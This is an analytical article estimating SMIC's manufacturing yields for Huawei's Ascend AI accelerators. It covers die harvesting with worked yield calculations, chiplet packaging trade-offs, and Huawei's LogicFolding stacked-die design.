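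TD Cowen's estimate for phone chips is a yield of 60 to 70 per cent at 137 mm². The same process should yield 8 to 18 per cent at 665 mm² under the Poisson model and 17 to 26 per cent under the negative binomial. Seeds's formula, the most optimistic, gives at most 32 per cent. The estimate therefore fits CSIS's 20 per cent fairly well. It fits 40 per cent only if that figure includes partly disabled dies or if many phone chips fail for reasons unrelated to their size.

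A model by the consultant Sam Wang seems to allow for one of these. LaPedus quotes Wang's yield estimates for three Huawei chips on a 7 nm-class process, a phone processor and two AI accelerators, which range from 46 per cent down to 25 per cent. If those two figures belong to dies of 137 and 665 mm², yield falls too slowly with die size for any of the four formulas to fit on its own. The figures would fit a defect density of only 0.12 per cm² combined with a loss of nearly half of all dies regardless of size. They would also fit a model that counts accelerators with some cores disabled as working. Wang made the estimates under "certain assumptions", so they cannot show which reading is right.

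### Estimates for N+3

Press stories often describe SMIC's newest process as 5 nm, which has caused confusion. In 2025, Chinese reports said a Huawei laptop had a 5 nm processor, but the chip analysis firm TechInsights examined it and found the older N+2 process, as LaPedus recounts. TechInsights later confirmed that the Kirin 9030 uses the newer N+3, but judged that process much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes (TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025)).

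Estimates of SMIC's 5 nm yields are no firmer. TD Cowen believed in 2025 that the company's "5.5 nm" process was still on a pilot line and yielding under 20 per cent. Wang's model gives 36 to 15 per cent for the same three kinds of chip on a 5 nm-class process. A Korean article posted in translation on SemiWiki, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, gives an expected yield of about 30 per cent and a price 50 per cent above TSMC's. It doesn't give the die size, so the yield can't be converted into a single defect density. Under the Poisson formula, 30 per cent implies 0.88 defects per cm² for a phone chip and 0.18 for an Ascend die. According to Wccftech, a rumour put the yield at 60 to 70 per cent, but a rival leaker dismissed it as invented.

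In March 2026, TechInsights argued that SMIC's N+3 process works for phone chips but will have low yields on the much larger dies that data centres need, because of the limits of DUV lithography and because the process is new (TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026)). It acknowledged that China might carry on anyway out of national pride.

Huawei has gone ahead anyway, with a smaller die. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, uses N+3 for its 400 mm² compute dies. If N+3 yielded 60 per cent on the 140 mm² Kirin, the Poisson model would give a yield of 23 per cent at 400 mm², compared with 9 per cent at the old size of 665 mm². TechInsights had noted in *The $100 Billion Question* that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields, so its doubts apply mainly to dies of the old size.

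### Why Ascend shipments are weak evidence about SMIC

Huawei has shipped hundreds of thousands of Ascends, but that does not show that SMIC's yields are decent, because TSMC made many of the logic dies. TechNode described the 910C as a chip that SMIC was mass-producing, but TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples it took apart, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Other 910Cs may contain SMIC dies.

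TSMC made the original Ascend 910 openly until September 2020. After the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, Huawei redesigned the compute die for SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei later got TSMC dies again through intermediaries, in breach of the export controls. Epoch AI identifies one intermediary as Sophgo.

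Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC differ. Government sources told CSIS that Huawei had more than 2 million, while SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). Epoch AI estimates the value of the 7 nm wafers at about $500 million. If 55 per cent of the 80 dies on each wafer worked, 2 million good dies would have taken about 45,000 wafers, and 2.9 million would have taken about 66,000. At Epoch AI's total, the lower count is right if Huawei's intermediary paid TSMC around $11,000 a wafer, and SemiAnalysis's is right if the price was nearer $7,600. According to Tom's Hardware, the CSIS report contains several inaccuracies.

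Either stockpile could account for most of what Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be two-die 910Cs. Together these need about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of packages fail. A stockpile of 2.9 million dies would cover all of them without any from SMIC. Patel and colleagues think SMIC contributed, but say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. They add that SMIC had given Ascend only a small share of its capacity because phone chips were better business at those yields.

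The shipment counts are also uncertain. The Financial Times put 2024 shipments at 200,000 Ascends, less than half of SemiAnalysis's total. For 2025, it reported a plan of 400,000, while Mizuho expected 700,000.

Even an accurate count of SMIC-made dies would not be enough to calculate the yield, because output also depends on how many wafers SMIC starts. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Making 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers at 16 good dies per wafer, or 50,000 wafers at 32.

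### What remains unknown

Shipments should become better evidence of SMIC's yields as the TSMC dies run out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected them to run out within nine months. But the Ascend 950 has a new die on a new process, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory can limit shipments even when good logic dies are plentiful.

SMIC's accounts are little help in estimating its yields. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited AI-related demand for chips such as power-management parts, specialty memory and controllers, most of which foundries make on much older processes.

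The best-sourced yield figures for Ascend chips are now almost two years old. If CSIS's figure of 20 per cent was right in March 2025, and SMIC has since cut its defects at the average rate in Leachman's survey, the yield would now be about 68 per cent. At the rate of the slowest company in the survey, it would be about 36 per cent. The survey covered a much older generation of chips, and public evidence doesn't rule out either figure or a yield that has barely changed.

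CSIS's "unknown share" of partly working dies matters just as much. If most of the imperfect dies have only one or two bad cores, Huawei could sell far more than 20 per cent of the dies, as long as its customers accepted slower chips. If most have faults in their shared circuitry, it could not. SMIC's yields may soon not be the only ones that matter. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC, at the government's direction, is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese foundry, which will have to work through its own yield problems on the same processes.

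## Switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the chip

A large share of imperfect accelerator dies can still be usable. If a particle breaks one of 25 cores, the other 24 can still compute, as long as the manufacturer can isolate the broken one. Companies can switch off the faulty cores and sell the rest of the die, a practice engineers call die harvesting.

### How a faulty die becomes a product

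Testing starts before the wafer is cut into dies. A machine presses fine probes onto each die's contacts, feeds in patterns of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The cores of an accelerator are identical, so the machine can send the same patterns to all of them at once. *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (Sadi and Guin, 2020) describes such a procedure for the circuits that fill the cores, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. For a 16-bit circuit, 217 test patterns detected 98.7 per cent of the 8,755 possible faults of the simplest kind, in which one point is stuck at 0 or 1.

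The manufacturer then disables the cores that failed, usually by blowing fuses on the die. Sadi and Guin also propose storing a list of faulty circuits in a small memory on the chip, so software can avoid using them.

A core can pass these tests and still run too slowly or use too much power, which is parametric loss on the scale of a single core. If all the cores share one clock speed, the slowest limits the rest, and the manufacturer must either slow the whole chip or switch that core off. The manufacturer then sorts the dies into grades by number of working cores, speed and power draw, a process called binning, and charges more for the better grades.

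Designers often plan for defects by putting more cores on the die than any product will use, so a die with a few broken cores still meets the full specification. They can sell the best dies as the flagship, with a few cores switched off, and worse dies of the same design as a cheaper model with more cores switched off.

### Which accelerators ship with cores switched off

Selling chips with faulty cores switched off is an old and common practice. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, an American maker of wafer-sized processors, gives the example of Intel's 2006 two-core chip, which Intel sold as a single-core model if one core was faulty.

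Nvidia's H100 has 144 core blocks on its 814 mm² die. According to Nvidia (2022), 132 of them are active in the flagship version and 114 in the plug-in card version. Some of the shared circuitry is also off in both versions, which use 10 of the die's 12 memory controllers and 50 of its 60 megabytes of shared cache.

Random defects alone probably don't explain why Nvidia switches off 12 blocks on its best product. Cerebras assumes 0.1 defects per cm² for TSMC's 5 nm process, which is about 0.8 per die. Nvidia does not give its reasons, but spare blocks also make up for clusters of defects and for cores that are too slow or use too much power, and they let every flagship chip have the same specification.

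The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's technical documents and found 30 to 32 active cores on the first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, but only 20 to 25 on the 910B, which SMIC made. CSET thought that Huawei had either kept a 32-core die and switched off many cores because of poor yields, or designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more out of each wafer. Die photographs described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* fit neither explanation exactly. The 910B appears to have 25 cores, but its die measures 665 mm², against 456 mm² for the original.

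If that count is right, the 20-core models have a fifth of their cores switched off. CSET's data also show grading by clock speed and memory. Its performance formula implies that the 910B3 and 910B4 both have 20 cores, but the 910B4 runs at 1.65 GHz instead of 1.8 GHz and has half the memory.

Huawei's top models seem to have had no spare cores at first. CSET believes the 910B1 went from 25 active cores to 24. An early specification for the 910C listed 50 cores, which would have required every core on both dies to work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on the system that links 384 of these chips, lists 24 matrix cores per die. The drop to 24 is weak evidence about SMIC's yields, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies and allowing for one bad core makes sense on a good process too.

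The Ascend 950 has a fuller range of grades. *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators, summarises a Huawei white paper that gives the 950 36 cores across its two compute dies. Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 active cores, and the 950PR, which has slower memory, with 32 or 28.

| Chip | Cores present | Cores active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, flagship | 144 | 132 | 92% |
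| Nvidia H100, plug-in card | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| Ascend 910B | 25 | 20 to 25 | 80–100% |
| Ascend 910C, each die | 25 (if the same as the 910B) | 24 | 96% |
| Ascend 950DT | 36 | 36, 32 or 28 | 100%, 89% or 78% |
| Ascend 950PR | 36 | 32 or 28 | 89% or 78% |

The Ascend 950's advertised 2 petaflops is the rating of the 36-core grade, but Huawei's systems use lower grades. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips at 114.1 petaflops, or 1.78 per chip, which matches the 32-core grade. Its eight-chip server works out at 1.56 petaflops per chip, which matches the 28-core grade. The Atlas 350 card, built on the 950PR, also went on sale at 1.56 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). At these lower ratings, Nvidia's B300 is 7.6 or 8.6 times as fast as the Ascend, compared with the 6.75 times that Epoch AI calculated from the 2-petaflop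 rating.

Huawei doesn't say why the cores are off, so they aren't necessarily a sign of poor yield at SMIC. Heat may be part of the reason. The 28-core grade appears in an air-cooled server and a card without its own fan, while the 32-core grade goes into a liquid-cooled cabinet.

### A worked example with 25 cores

The yield gained by switching off faulty cores depends on how the die's area is split between cores and shared circuitry. In an illustrative 665 mm² die, 25 cores cover 60 per cent of the area, so each core measures about 16 mm² and the shared circuitry takes up 266 mm². Suppose the company can sell any die with at least 20 working cores and no flaws in the shared circuitry.

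The Poisson formula gives p, the chance that a single core has no fatal flaw. At a defect density of 0.5 per cm², p is exp(−0.16 × 0.5), or 92.3 per cent. If cores fail independently, the chance that exactly k of n cores work follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cores out of n. The chance that all 25 cores work is only 13.6 per cent. Adding up the chances of having 20 through 25 working cores gives 99.0 per cent, so almost every die has enough.

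The shared circuitry must also be free of defects, which has a probability of exp(−2.66 × 0.5), or 26.4 per cent. Multiplying this by the probability that enough cores work gives a sellable yield of 26.2 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for perfect dies. The table repeats the calculation for other defect densities and minimum numbers of working cores.

| Cores that must work | D = 0.1 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
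|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 51.4% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| At least 24 | 72.1% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| At least 23 | 76.1% | 47.7% | 18.5% |
| At least 22 | 76.6% | 50.6% | 23.3% |
| At least 20 | 76.6% | 51.4% | 26.2% |
| No minimum (shared circuitry only) | 76.6% | 51.4% | 26.4% |

At D = 0.5, a wafer with room for 80 of these dies yields 3 perfect dies and 21 sellable ones. Harvesting helps the worst processes most. A foundry at D = 0.1 gets 14 times as many perfect dies per wafer as one at D = 0.5, but only about three times as many sellable ones. Harvesting therefore removes much of the yield penalty that the export controls are meant to impose, though a threefold penalty is still heavy.

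Allowing for one bad core gives most of the gain at moderate defect densities. At D = 0.25 it doubles the yield, from 19 to 38 per cent. That would explain why Huawei cut the 910B1 from 25 cores to 24, which reduced computing power per chip by only 4 per cent.

Switching off faulty cores may also explain why reports of Ascend yields disagreed. At a density of 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 20 per cent of 665 mm² dies are perfect, which is CSIS's figure. In the example, 40 per cent of dies at that density, the Financial Times's figure, have at least 24 working cores. The 910C's specification is 24 cores per die, so a die with one bad core would not have counted as degraded, and customers' dislike of degraded chips would not have mattered. The assumed layout makes little difference, as the share is 36 per cent if cores cover half of the die and 43 per cent if they cover 70 per cent. The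 match with both figures could still be a coincidence. The explanation also fails if CSIS's source already counted dies with 24 working cores as perfect, in which case the defect density would be nearly 0.4.

An earlier figure of 20 per cent for the 910B had the same ambiguity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* notes that translations of the original Korean report differed on whether four out of five chips were unusable or merely had defects. Tom's Hardware guessed that 20 per cent were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the others at lower performance. At the defect density that leaves 20 per cent of chips perfect in the example, about another 32 per cent have 20 to 24 working cores, and the remaining 48 per cent are scrap.

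When defects cluster, as in the negative binomial model with α = 2, 14 per cent of the example dies are perfect at D = 0.5 and about 36 per cent are sellable. The final yield is higher than under the Poisson model, but harvesting multiplies the share of usable dies by 2.6 instead of 7. Dies hit by a cluster tend to have several flaws, which makes it more likely that one of them is in the shared circuitry.

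### Why the shared circuitry sets the limit

In every column of the table, yield levels off once the company tolerates a few bad cores. At D = 0.5, lowering the requirement from 22 working cores to 20 adds 3 percentage points. Dropping the requirement altogether adds only another 0.2 points, because nearly all of the dies still rejected have a flaw in their shared circuitry, which spare cores cannot fix.

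Spare cores also take up room. Suppose the company wants 25 working cores on every chip and adds spares of 16 mm² each to the 665 mm² die. At D = 0.5, it gets about 3 good dies per wafer with no spares, 13 with two and 18 with five. With eight spares it gets 17, because the die has grown to nearly 800 mm² and fewer fit on the wafer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, found the same pattern in a cost model of a processor made of small dies with 12 cores each. The complete chip cost least with two spare cores per die. With six, each die cost more than it would have with none. Their model assumes a 14 nm process, so the exact numbers may not carry over to SMIC's.

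### Raising the ceiling

A better way to raise the yield is to make the shared circuitry repairable. Much of it is usually memory, which engineers can repair more easily than logic. They build a few extra rows of memory cells into each block, and when a test finds a bad row, they set the chip to use a spare instead. Sadi and Guin note that manufacturers generally handle faults in on-chip memory with spare rows and error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the chip can detect and fix a wrong one. Memory makers also use spare rows in HBM.

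The example is pessimistic because it assumes that any defect in the shared circuitry ruins the chip. If spare rows and similar measures protected half of the 266 mm², the ceiling at D = 0.5 would rise from 26 to 51 per cent. The 910B's ceiling could be well above the example's. According to CSET, Huawei increased the die's largest cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, and if that cache has spare rows, much of the shared area is repairable.

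The connections between cores also need protection. In the design that Liu and colleagues model, each core sends data through a small switch called a router, and a broken router can cut off a healthy core. Adding a spare router to a row lets cores switch to the next working router. Routers are much smaller than cores, so the first spares add little to the cost, but the extra wiring eventually causes failures of its own. In their model, the cost per working die was lowest with four spare routers. Engineers can also add spare lanes to the links between dies, which take up very little area.

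Memory controllers are harder to duplicate, but a company can leave some of them off. Nvidia does this on the H100, and Huawei appears to do the same on the lower grade of the Ascend 950PR. The 32-core version has 128 gigabytes of memory and 128 megabytes of shared cache, while the 28-core version has 112 gigabytes and 112 megabytes. If an eighth of the memory system can be off, a die with a flaw there may still be usable. The resulting chip has an eighth less memory bandwidth, which matters most for work that depends on moving data quickly.

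Smaller cores reduce the computing power lost to each defect, but they don't raise the ceiling. At D = 0.5, the example die loses an average of 7.7 per cent of its cores. If the same area held 100 cores of 4 mm², it would lose 2 per cent. Cerebras estimates that a defect disables about 6 mm² of an H100 and 0.05 mm² of its own wafer-scale processor, although it concedes that the H100 figure is probably too high. Splitting the area into smaller cores also leaves less of it for arithmetic, because every core needs its own control circuits and connections.

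Shrinking the die helps with both problems. The Ascend 950's compute dies measure about 400 mm², and they carry less shared circuitry because separate dies handle input and output. If each compute die has 18 cores on 60 per cent of its area, 14 per cent of dies would have no defects at D = 0.5. About 40 per cent would have at least 16 working cores, half the number needed for the 32-core grade, and 45 per cent would have at least 14.

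Harvested chips have costs that yield figures leave out. A die with 20 of its 25 cores working needs a package and usually as much HBM as a full one, so each unit of computing power costs more to assemble. When HBM is the scarcest part, as Epoch AI thinks it is for Huawei, an extra harvested die without memory adds nothing to output. A buyer also needs 125 of these chips to match 100 full ones, which takes more networking and more power for memory and links.

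Harvesting can also shorten a chip's useful life. In the model of Liu and colleagues, two spare cores gave the lowest purchase cost, but six gave the lowest cost per unit of lifetime computing because spares can replace parts that fail in service. On a poor process, factory testing uses up most of the spares, so fewer remain for later failures.

### Running neural networks on faulty hardware

A harvested chip computes correctly because its faulty cores are switched off. A more radical idea is to leave some faulty circuits running. Neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors, so a chip that gets the last digits of some multiplications wrong might still be good enough.

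Sadi and Guin tested this in 2020 by simulating an accelerator with 16,384 multiplying circuits and running image-recognition networks on it. With 5 per cent of the circuits faulty, the networks usually lost less than 1 per cent of their accuracy when the right label had to be among their five best guesses, and up to 1.5 per cent when it had to be their first. The loss reached 2.2 per cent in networks with 30 per cent of their filter weights removed, a common way to save computation.

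The 5 per cent figure covers only faults that affect the lowest-order bits of a result, such as the last two bits in the 8-bit format. Sadi and Guin switch off any circuit with a more serious fault. Only 24 of 878 possible faults in their 8-bit design, and 1,188 of 8,755 in their 16-bit design, were mild enough to tolerate. If real defects occur in similar proportions, between 86 and 97 per cent of faulty circuits would still have to be switched off, and tolerating the rest would rescue few chips.

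Sadi and Guin's more useful contribution may be a way to switch off parts smaller than a core. A 910B core performs 8,704 operations per clock cycle, so disabling a whole core over one broken multiplier wastes thousands of good circuits. On chips whose multipliers work independently, the manufacturer can disable just the faulty ones, and speed falls in proportion. Other accelerators pass data through a grid of multipliers in lockstep. For these, Sadi and Guin bypass a faulty multiplier by feeding zeros to its whole column, so the chip loses one column of the grid for each fault. Neither method fixes faults in the shared circuitry.

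These results also transfer poorly to today's large models. The tested networks date from the 1990s to 2015 and process one image at a time. A language model feeds each word it generates back in as input, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Large models also increasingly run on 4-bit numbers, including on the Ascend 950, which leaves them less precision to spare.

Training is even riskier because thousands of chips work on one model and combine their results after every step, so wrong numbers from one chip can reach all the others. Sadi and Guin themselves switch off every faulty circuit during training, and they recommend fault-free chips for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars.

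Operators worry most about undetected faults. They can replace a chip that crashes, but a chip that occasionally returns wrong numbers without warning can spoil days of training. Engineers call these silent errors, and an operator may have to rerun the work on different machines to find the faulty chip. The chip's maker can map known faults and keep work away from them, but no test finds every fault. Sadi and Guin's test of the 16-bit circuit missed more than one in a hundred simulated faults, even though these were of the simplest kind.

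When the process is poor, more of the dies that pass testing are faulty. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the share of passing dies that are actually good. With a test that is right 99 per cent of the time, a foundry where 90 per cent of dies are good ships about one bad die in 900. A foundry where 20 per cent are good ships about one in 26, because more bad dies go through the test. SMIC or Huawei could compensate with longer and stricter testing, but that adds cost and rejects more of the marginal dies that harvesting is meant to save.

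## Building one processor from several smaller dies

Harvesting saves dies with broken cores, but a flaw in the shared circuitry still ruins a die, and large dies are more likely to have such flaws. A designer can instead make smaller dies, called chiplets, and join several in one package to act as one processor. The American company AMD builds server processors this way, and Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 910C each contain two large logic dies. Those in the 910C total 1,330 mm², far more than a lithography machine can print as one piece, so chiplets also allow processors too large to make as a single die.

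### Why the dies need testing first

Cutting a large die in half does not by itself raise the yield of working processors. At a defect density of D = 0.5 per cm², the Poisson formula gives an 800 mm² die a yield of 1.8 per cent and a 400 mm² die a yield of 13.5 per cent. If a company joined two randomly chosen smaller dies, both would work 0.135 × 0.135 = 1.8 per cent of the time, because the same 800 mm² would still have to be free of flaws.

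The gain comes from testing the dies before assembly and throwing the bad ones away. Engineers call a die that has passed such a test a known good die. A flaw then costs the company 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. To get 800 mm² of good logic from n equal dies, the foundry has to process

S = 800 / exp(−8D/n)

square millimetres of silicon, where 8/n is the area of each die in square centimetres.

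| Dies per processor | Area of each die | Silicon needed at D = 0.5 | Silicon needed at D = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 43,700 mm² | 5,900 mm² |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 5,900 mm² | 2,200 mm² |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 2,200 mm² | 1,300 mm² |
| 8 | 100 mm² | 1,300 mm² | 1,030 mm² |

At D = 0.5, a single-die processor would use more than half a wafer, while one wafer could supply about 30 four-die processors.

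These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of chiplets, because real flaws cluster. Under the negative binomial model with α = 2, the silicon needed at D = 0.5 is 7,200 mm² for one die, 3,200 for two, 1,800 for four and 1,250 for eight. Going from one die to eight then cuts the silicon needed by a factor of about six, rather than 33. Clustering also makes assembling untested dies worse than not splitting the processor. About 11 per cent of single 800 mm² dies would work, but only 6 per cent of random pairs of 400 mm² dies, because random pairing often joins a die from a clean patch of wafer to one from a patch with many flaws.

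### What assembly takes back

The circuits that chiplets use to exchange data take up room that could hold cores. Feng and Ma assume that these circuits fill 10 per cent of each chiplet, a figure they take from AMD's server processors. A two-chiplet design with 800 mm² of other logic then needs two dies of 444 mm². At D = 0.5, the silicon needed per working processor rises from 5,900 to 8,200 mm², or 39 per cent, because the dies are larger and a smaller share of them work.

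The links between chiplets also take time and energy. In *Chiplet-Gym*, Mishty and Sadi (2024) model an accelerator whose chiplets form a grid and pass data from neighbour to neighbour. In a grid of m by n chiplets, the longest trip takes m + n − 2 hops, or one hop for two chiplets, two for four and four for eight. Each hop adds delay. But Mishty and Sadi estimate that sending data between packages takes at least ten times as much power and time as sending it within one. For a company that cannot make large dies, the realistic alternative to a multi-chiplet package is often several separate packages, which would need much more time and power to exchange data.

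Imperfect testing is less of a problem when a processor is split into more dies. With the formula that Liu and colleagues use, at D = 0.5, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time lets a bad die into about 12 per cent of two-die processors, 7 per cent of four-die processors and 5 per cent of eight-die processors. More dies give more chances for a mistake, but smaller dies yield better, so there are fewer bad ones for the test to miss.

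The largest loss comes at the packaging stage. The interposer beneath the dies is itself a big piece of silicon that can have flaws. The manufacturer can make and test it before attaching anything, which Feng and Ma call the chip-last method. In the chip-first method the wiring goes on around dies already in place, so bad wiring wastes good dies. Even chip-last assembly can fail when the dies go on. Feng and Ma put the value of the good parts that a company loses, for each package that works, at

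G × (1/(bⁿ × s) − 1)

where G is the cost of the good parts in one package, b is the chance that one attachment succeeds, n is the number of attachments, and s is the chance that the interposer joins properly to the base of the package.

For the Ascend 910C, CSIS's industry sources put the packaging yield at about 75 per cent, while Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent in its production model. At 75 per cent, Huawei uses four sets of good parts for every three working 910Cs. The stockpile of 2 million TSMC dies, enough for a million 910Cs if every package worked, would make 750,000. Unless Huawei could salvage parts from the failures, it would lose 500,000 good logic dies and 2 million stacks of HBM.

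A 910C contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so it needs ten attachments. If failed attachments caused all the losses, each attachment would succeed 97.2 per cent of the time. We can use that rate to estimate how more chiplets would affect a package with eight HBM stacks. The table also includes the 10 per cent for links, except in the single-die case.

| Logic dies | Packages that work | Silicon per working processor, D = 0.5 | Silicon per working processor, D = 0.25 |
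|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 56,600 mm² | 7,700 mm² |
| 2 | 75% | 10,900 mm² | 3,600 mm² |
| 4 | 71% | 3,800 mm² | 2,200 mm² |
| 8 | 63% | 2,500 mm² | 1,900 mm² |

On a poor process, splitting the die still saves a lot of silicon, but every package that fails also wastes its HBM. Going from two logic dies to eight at D = 0.25 nearly halves the silicon per processor but cuts the number of processors that a fixed supply of HBM can support by 16 per cent. If Epoch AI is right that memory is Huawei's scarcest part, that would be a bad trade at the moment.

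Feng and Ma's cost model supports the same conclusion for processes with fewer defects. In their comparison with AMD's figures, chiplets saved up to half the cost of the dies, but packaging made up 30 per cent of the cost of a 16-core processor. For a 900 mm² system at 7 nm on a silicon interposer, packaging cost about as much as the chips. Splitting a 5 nm system into five chiplets instead of three saved less than 10 per cent of the cost of die defects. These results assume defect densities that SMIC may not have reached, and further splitting is more worthwhile on a process with more defects.

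Designing an extra die also has a fixed cost, mainly for the masks that carry its patterns. Feng and Ma calculate that splitting an 800 mm² system at 5 nm into two different chiplets pays off only at about two million units. Huawei avoids much of this cost by reusing dies. The 910C uses the 910B's die, and both versions of the Ascend 950 use the same compute die.

Liu and colleagues also account for how long the processor lasts. A package with more chiplets has more parts that can fail in service, and a spare core on one chiplet cannot replace a broken core on another. As they raised the amount of computing required, the designs that were cheapest per unit of lifetime computing always had two to four working chiplets and one or two spares, but the number of spare cores grew. Smaller dies might do better on a process with more defects than the one they modelled.

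### From two dies of 665 mm² to two of 400 mm²

When Huawei shrank the 910C's compute dies for the Ascend 950, the number that fit on a wafer rose from about 80 to 143. The gain in yield depends on the defect density of the process.

| Defect density | Perfect dies, 665 mm² | Perfect dies, 400 mm² | Gain in good silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.1 | 51–56% | 67–69% | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
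| D = 0.25 | 19–30% | 37–44% | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| D = 0.5 | 4–14% | 14–25% | 1.9 to 4.0 times |

In each range, one end comes from the Poisson model and the other from the negative binomial with α = 2. The gain in good silicon is lower than the gain in good dies because each die is smaller. Harvesting shrinks the advantage further because it already makes many of the large dies sellable. In the previous section's illustrative layouts, the sellable share at D = 0.5 rises from 26 per cent of the old dies to 45 per cent of the new.

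The top row helps explain the timing. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whose 7 nm process had few enough defects to make 665 mm² dies at a reasonable cost. Shrinking the die would have gained Huawei little there, but it could double the output of each wafer on SMIC's process.

But the 950 also moved from N+2 to the newer N+3, and new processes usually start with more defects. The old die has 1.66 times the area of the new one, so if N+3 has at least 1.66 times the defect density of N+2, the new die yields no better than the old one. Outsiders have no figure for either process that would settle this.

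This approach leaves each package with 40 per cent less logic silicon. Moving input and output to separate dies partly offsets the loss by freeing room on the compute dies. N+3 logic is also about 22 per cent denser than N+2 logic, based on the cell sizes that Ahmad and Wagner measured, so 800 mm² of N+3 holds as much as 980 mm² of N+2. Even so, the number of working cores fell from 48 to at most 36.

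How much computing power Huawei gave up depends on the number format. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half of an H100. Its forecast of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 consists of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs, which implies a rating of almost 0.8 for each 910C. These ratings make the newer chip about a third weaker, but they use 8-bit arithmetic for the 950 and 16-bit for the 910C, which does not support the 8-bit format. Because the 910C gains no speed from switching to 8-bit numbers, the 950 is faster in that format, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second against 780 trillion. Its lead is larger still in the 4-bit format. Huawei seems to have made up for the lost silicon mostly by supporting lower-precision formats, which help only with work that tolerates low precision.

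Huawei will have to make its packages larger. Its roadmap doubles performance in each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20 per cent, so the remaining factor of 3.3 must come from elsewhere. If all of it came from extra silicon, each package would need some 2,700 mm² of compute dies, or nearly seven dies of the present size. With eight HBM stacks, the package would need 15 attachments, and at the 910C's implied success rate per attachment, only 65 per cent of packages would work. Better circuit design could supply some of the gain, and packaging yields should improve with practice. But Nvidia's packages are growing too. TSMC's roadmap takes them from 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so larger packages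 alone will not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

### Folding a chip into two layers

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of one another, which it calls LogicFolding. In ordinary stacks, such as HBM, solder balls join the layers, but they are too large and too far apart to carry all the signals inside a processor core. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, in which the manufacturer polishes two silicon surfaces very flat, lines up the small copper pads on each, and fuses the pads directly. B. W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan says in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* that this raises the number of connections on a 4 cm² chip from about 12,000 to over a million.

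With that many connections, a designer can divide a single core between two layers. A signal that would otherwise cross the core on a long horizontal wire can take a short vertical connection instead. Shorter wires carry signals faster and need fewer amplifiers, which saves power.

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that Huawei launched in September 2026. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the chip consists of two dies of about 121 mm² each. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that SMIC appears to make the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. In the fastest core, most of the computing circuits are on the upper die, directly above the caches that feed them. Power and signals reach the upper die through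 about 80,000 vertical wires that pass through the lower one. The space around these wires takes up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area.

It is unclear how much logic Huawei has really stacked. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, points out that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already puts cache on a separate bonded die, although Huawei's connections are much denser and each major block spans both layers. The arrangement makes sense for yield, because cache is easy to repair with spare rows and the older process probably has fewer defects.

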